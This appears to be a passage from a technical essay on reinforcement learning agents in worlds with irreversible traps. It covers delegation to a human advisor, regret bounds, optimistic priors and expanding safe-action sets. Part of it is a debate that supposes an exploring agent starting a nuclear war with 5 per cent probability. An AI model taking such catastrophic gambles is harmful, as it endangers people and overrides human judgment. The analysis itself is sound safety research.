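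Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the three other agents. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps (± 2.5 points). Deferrals declined slowly, perhaps because Mentee had so much to learn about the mentor. Its class contained 15^100 possible mentor policies, all equally likely at first, or about 391 bits of uncertainty.

The comparison favours Mentee, since none of its rivals had a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee's own caution probably came from its prior, which initially gave every tile a one-in-four chance of being a trap. A step onto an unvisited tile therefore risked an average loss of 7.5 per step, against a gain of at most 0.75 from a dispenser. Mentee doesn't infer that a tile is dangerous from the mentor avoiding it, because it treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. With a more confident prior, it might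 have walked into a trap by itself.

### Delegating to a sane advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes stronger assumptions and proves a bound on all losses from the first step onward, including irreversible ones. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent can observe the state and knows the reward for each one. It has N hypotheses, one of which is true, and each describes both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. At every step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, and when it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the next state.

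The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It takes only actions that lose no long-run value. As γ approaches 1, the best value attainable after the action must equal the best value attainable before it.
- With probability greater than some fixed ε, it takes an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1.

Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. Her 2017 work on delegative inverse reinforcement learning, where only the advisor could see the reward, had required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakened this requirement for agents that can observe the reward themselves.

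A sane advisor can still perform poorly. In a bandit every arm is safe, so an advisor that pulls arms at random is sane, but an agent that always delegated to it would lose a fixed share of the reward, however patient the agent was. The agent has to learn which actions are safe and then choose among them better than the advisor does.

It does this with a variant of Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If any hypothesis gives the action probability zero, the agent delegates. An action can pass this check even if the agent has never seen the advisor take it in that state, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe the method as if it could not. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise a very unlikely one could force it to delegate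 repeatedly. If this eliminates the hypothesis it is following, it takes any action that passes the check, or delegates, until the block ends.

In the world with two irreversible buttons, the agent needs to delegate only once. A sane advisor presses only the good button, whether that is A or B. Neither button passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. If the advisor presses A, the agent can infer that A is the good button and B is the trap, and it has lost nothing.

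For γ close enough to 1, the normalised regret under every hypothesis is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant, A the number of actions, and τ a measure of the largest recoverable loss, in steps' worth of reward, averaged over the hypotheses. The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret therefore falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

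The bound is still very loose. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and C taken as 1, it falls below 0.01 only when the horizon exceeds about 3 × 10^16 steps. At that horizon, the bound on delegations is in the millions. The agent also needs to know γ in advance to set its block length and threshold.

The requirement that the advisor never enter a trap is hard to relax. If an advisor makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 actions, a thousand delegations carry a risk of almost 10 per cent. Modelling this advisor realistically would increase the danger, because the agent checks only whether the advisor might take an action. If the agent's hypotheses allowed for a rare slip of any kind, every action would pass this check and the agent would never delegate on grounds of safety.

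The advisor must also be sane in situations that the agent has created. In the discussion of Kosoy's 2018 agenda, a reader imagined an AI that was partway through building a nuclear reactor when it handed control to an advisor who didn't understand reactors. Kosoy proposed that the advisor record its reasoning in a diary, which the agent must also keep up. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so an agent that had learned from the advisor wouldn't either. The reader replied that this essentially amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but thought it an advantage that transparency would come from the method itself, without a separate technique.

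Extending the result beyond finitely many states requires a further assumption. Kosoy has suggested assuming that the advisor's path never strays too far from the optimal one, measured by the time it would take to return. Another researcher objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy replied that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

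The choice between the two methods depends on what the designer can assume. Mentee works in every computable environment and with any mentor whose policy is in its class, but it is guaranteed only to match the mentor eventually, at no guaranteed rate and with no protection from its own mistakes. Kosoy's agent comes close to the best possible performance from the start, but only if its finite list contains an exact description of the world and of a flawless advisor. In the world with two irreversible buttons, Mentee's formula gives it at least a one-in-five chance of choosing the first action itself. If its prior favours the wrong button, it is ruined with at least that probability, even though a competent mentor is available.

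### Settling for near Bayes-optimality

If no advisor is available, a designer could stop comparing the agent with one that knew the environment. The Bayes regret of a policy is the sum of two parts,

BR_γ(π) = I_γ + G_γ(π),

where

I_γ = Σ_ν w(ν) · V*_{ν,γ} − V*_{ξ,γ} and G_γ(π) = V*_{ξ,γ} − V^π_{ξ,γ}.

I_γ is the loss due to ignorance and is the same for every policy. G_γ is the amount by which π falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy. A family of policies is asymptotically Bayes-optimal if G_γ goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

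In a learnable class, I_γ also goes to zero, so the criterion is equivalent to vanishing Bayes regret. With traps, I_γ can stay large. In the red button example, if the kind world has weight 0.6, an agent that knew its world would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. The best policy without that knowledge is to press red, which gets 0.6, so I_γ is 0.2 at every γ. The Bayes-optimal agent gets 0 in the cruel world but still meets the criterion, because no other policy does better on average.

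This makes the criterion satisfiable in any class, but also entirely dependent on the prior. Even an agent whose dogmatic prior keeps it from ever touching a harmless button fully meets the criterion.

The other objection is computational. When there are traps, Thompson sampling can no longer replace Bayes-optimal planning as a way to save computation. Suppose the kind world has a weight of only 0.05. Pressing the safe button gives the agent no information about which world it is in, so about one draw in twenty selects the kind world, and the agent eventually presses red. For fixed block lengths, its value in the mixture approaches 0.05 as γ approaches 1, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps 0.5.

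In 2018 Kosoy suspected, but had not proved, that asymptotic Bayes-optimality is computationally feasible for some learnable classes but not in general. She later described exact Bayes-optimality as NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses. The problem is hard partly because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. With 30 deterministic hypotheses, up to about a billion subsets could remain consistent with the evidence, and the best action may differ between them.

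*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 restatement of her programme, suggests two ways around this. One is to look for approximation algorithms, which exist for many NP-hard problems. The designer would choose a baseline policy and measure how much of the possible improvement over it an algorithm achieves. If the baseline is worth 0.5 in the mixture and the Bayes-optimal policy 0.6, a policy worth 0.56 achieves 60 per cent. But nobody had shown that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is no harder than NP. If it is harder, a good approximation is much less likely.

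The other is a "metacognitive" agent that can run programs and learn from their outputs. Pressing an unknown button may be fatal, but running a program is usually harmless, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error, including those needed to plan well. It could then use this knowledge to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in a world with traps. The prior must still be chosen, and the agent has to survive long enough to learn.

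### A world that can be explored in layers

In 2018, Kosoy's preferred response was to ask what makes the real world manageable. Billions of years of evolution have not produced a gene that destroyed all life. Her tentative explanation was that large-scale destruction is difficult. One person or a small group can rarely lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on an untested policy. Human history would then roughly resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. She noted that this explanation gives little comfort about the risks from AI.

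Her first attempt to formalise the idea uses a sequence of learning algorithms A_0, A_1, A_2, …, each more powerful than the last. A_0 falls into traps at a rate of at most ε_0 per step and runs for T_0 steps, where ε_0 · T_0 is much smaller than 1. A_1 starts with what A_0 has learned, and this knowledge is assumed to keep A_1's rate below some small ε_1. The same applies to each later algorithm, so each new "layer of reality" is safe to explore once the agent has studied the earlier ones. If the first stage has a rate of one in a million and lasts 10,000 steps, its risk is at most 1 per cent. If each later stage carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 per cent.

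Kosoy raised the main objection herself. Whether earlier knowledge is enough depends on which other worlds the agent considers possible, so the condition applies to the whole prior and not to any one environment. The condition may then just mean that the prior is learnable. Requiring some base policy to avoid the traps is informative only if that policy must also satisfy another constraint, such as being easy to compute. Otherwise, for any learnable class, the learning algorithm itself can serve as the base policy.

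Her second attempt builds optimism into the prior. Starting from an unbiased prior w_0, it looks for a prior w that satisfies

w(μ) ∝ w_0(μ) · exp(−β · Reg(B_w, μ)),

where B_w is the Bayes-optimal policy for w, with some random errors added, and β sets the degree of optimism. Environments in which this agent would have high regret lose weight. The random errors also penalise environments in which a small slip is disastrous.

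In the red-button example, suppose w_0 gives the kind world a weight of 0.05, β is 10, and the random errors are negligible. If the agent presses red, its regret is 0 in the kind world and 1/2 in the cruel one. The formula then raises the kind world's weight to 0.89, which justifies pressing red. If the agent never presses red, its regret in the kind world is 1/2, and that world's weight drops to 0.0004, which justifies staying away. Both priors solve the equation, but the first makes the agent confident in a gamble that has only a 5 per cent chance of success under the unbiased prior. Kosoy considered allowing only solutions that no other solution improves on in every respect, but that would exclude neither prior here, because each does better than the other in one of the two worlds.

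The researcher she was debating called the equation a hack, because the agent would assume the world was kind to it "in a magical fashion" rather than in ways it had reason to expect. That researcher proposed starting from specific features of our universe. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally. Most effects of an action die away or become unpredictable noise. Small things often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. Parents and other well-disposed agents make the surroundings safer. Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly say that parents try to keep a child's world nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck.

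Kosoy thought these principles reasonable. She thought several of them amount to the claim that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it. That condition is a problem for the theory of powerful agents, because they may apply far more optimisation power than people have.

### Decisions on which a civilisation depends

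The same 2018 exchange also covered whether asymptotic optimality is a sensible goal for a system that makes decisions for a whole civilisation. Kosoy's critic argued that people avoid the largest traps by thinking, and that general principles extend to new cases further than learning theory can prove. Governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nuclear powers have so far deterred one another, without anyone first having to experience the catastrophe. No individual could have discovered the necessary science and policy in one lifetime. If a theory counts an outcome as recoverable whenever some people survive, it also counts the death of 99 per cent of humanity as recoverable.

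The critic's sharpest example concerned Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on hypotheses drawn from its posterior. Suppose the agent gives a 5 per cent chance to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be good in the long run, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. The agent would then start a war with a probability of 5 per cent in each learning period. The critic concluded that asymptotic optimality suits bounded problems but "can't apply to civilization-level steering problems", and preferred an agent that acts on a good fixed prior. Such an agent can leave an unlikely hypothesis untested.

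Kosoy replied that by learning she meant only that the agent doesn't know the environment at the start. The theory makes no assumption about how the agent thinks, and an agent whose beliefs already rule out an action never has to try it. Humanity knows from earlier experience that nuclear war is bad, so exploring the present layer wouldn't involve starting one. She was asking which environments make this possible repeatedly. She also doubted that the ozone case proved much, because no small group could have destroyed humanity that way and governments acted only after some damage was visible.

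She answered the 5 per cent example more tentatively. The agent would begin with a policy suited to the more likely hypothesis, that war is bad. That policy does poorly if war is good, so the agent would drop or heavily discount that possibility and then keep the peace. She thought a fixed-point equation might make this precise.

She also argued that some optimism has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Physicists began to worry seriously about particular experiments only when they knew enough to identify a specific danger, such as that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

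At one point the critic and Kosoy were using different definitions of a trap. The critic meant any set of states with no way out, which would imply that traps are everywhere because of the second law of thermodynamics. Kosoy meant, roughly, an action that loses long-term value in expectation. By Kosoy's definition, the heat death of the universe is not a trap if no action can prevent it.

The critic is right about guarantees that cover every computable environment, since these force the agent to run the dangerous experiment. The objection doesn't refute guarantees for a narrower class. The critic accepted studying such a class and objected only to the idea that an algorithm limited to it would be safe to run in our world. Kosoy's treatment of the 5 per cent hypothesis shows why this concern matters. Her agent keeps the peace by giving up on a possible world without evidence against it, so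 its guarantee no longer covers that world. The critic's agent would also keep the peace and lack a guarantee for that world. Kosoy's approach adds a statement of the conditions under which such restraint is correct, but somebody has to judge whether the world meets them.

Delegation is one way to supply that judgment. Kosoy's critic worried that an agent that relied on advisors would have to give up long-term predictions, because nobody can test them easily. Kosoy replied that the agent would not give them up in general. But where traps prevent a test, it has to rely on what it has learned from the advisor, which amounts to relying on human judgment.

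### Expanding the set of safe actions

In later posts Kosoy worked out a more concrete version of the layered world, which she calls the expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis specifies a set of safe actions for each state, including at least one that is optimal in the long run. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, which may add new actions to the safe set, and the agent then explores those too. It continues until it has found an optimal policy or can't extend the set.

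For example, a robot may know that the ground floor of a building is safe but not which of two lifts will drop it down the shaft. If an inspection report is posted on the ground floor, the robot can read it and then take the safe lift. Without a report, it has no action that is safe under both hypotheses, and the method offers no guarantee. Checking in advance which case applies takes time polynomial in the number of hypotheses and states, but deciding whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard.

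Kosoy summarised the underlying principle as optimism about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that it can resolve only with great loss. She hoped the principle would also improve regret bounds where there are no traps. Most known bounds depend on how damaging the agent's worst possible mistake is, even if the agent could easily learn to avoid it. Treating very damaging but reversible mistakes as near-traps might remove this dependence and allow faster learning.

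*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still lists the method as a direction for research. The hoped-for guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions. With a rich prior, however, the agent can at best establish approximately that an action is safe, because nearly every action is unsafe under some unlikely hypothesis. Kosoy expects any kind of optimality to be intractable for an agent that sometimes takes such risks. She suggests requiring only that the agent perform well once its posterior is close to one under which it can discover the safe actions step by step.

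According to the restatement, traps make Bayes-optimal planning intractable and leave it unclear how to define learnability or a rate of learning. The regret bounds in Appel and Kosoy (2025) and Kosoy and Pathak (2026) don't address either problem, because the agents in those papers get a fresh round or episode after every mistake.
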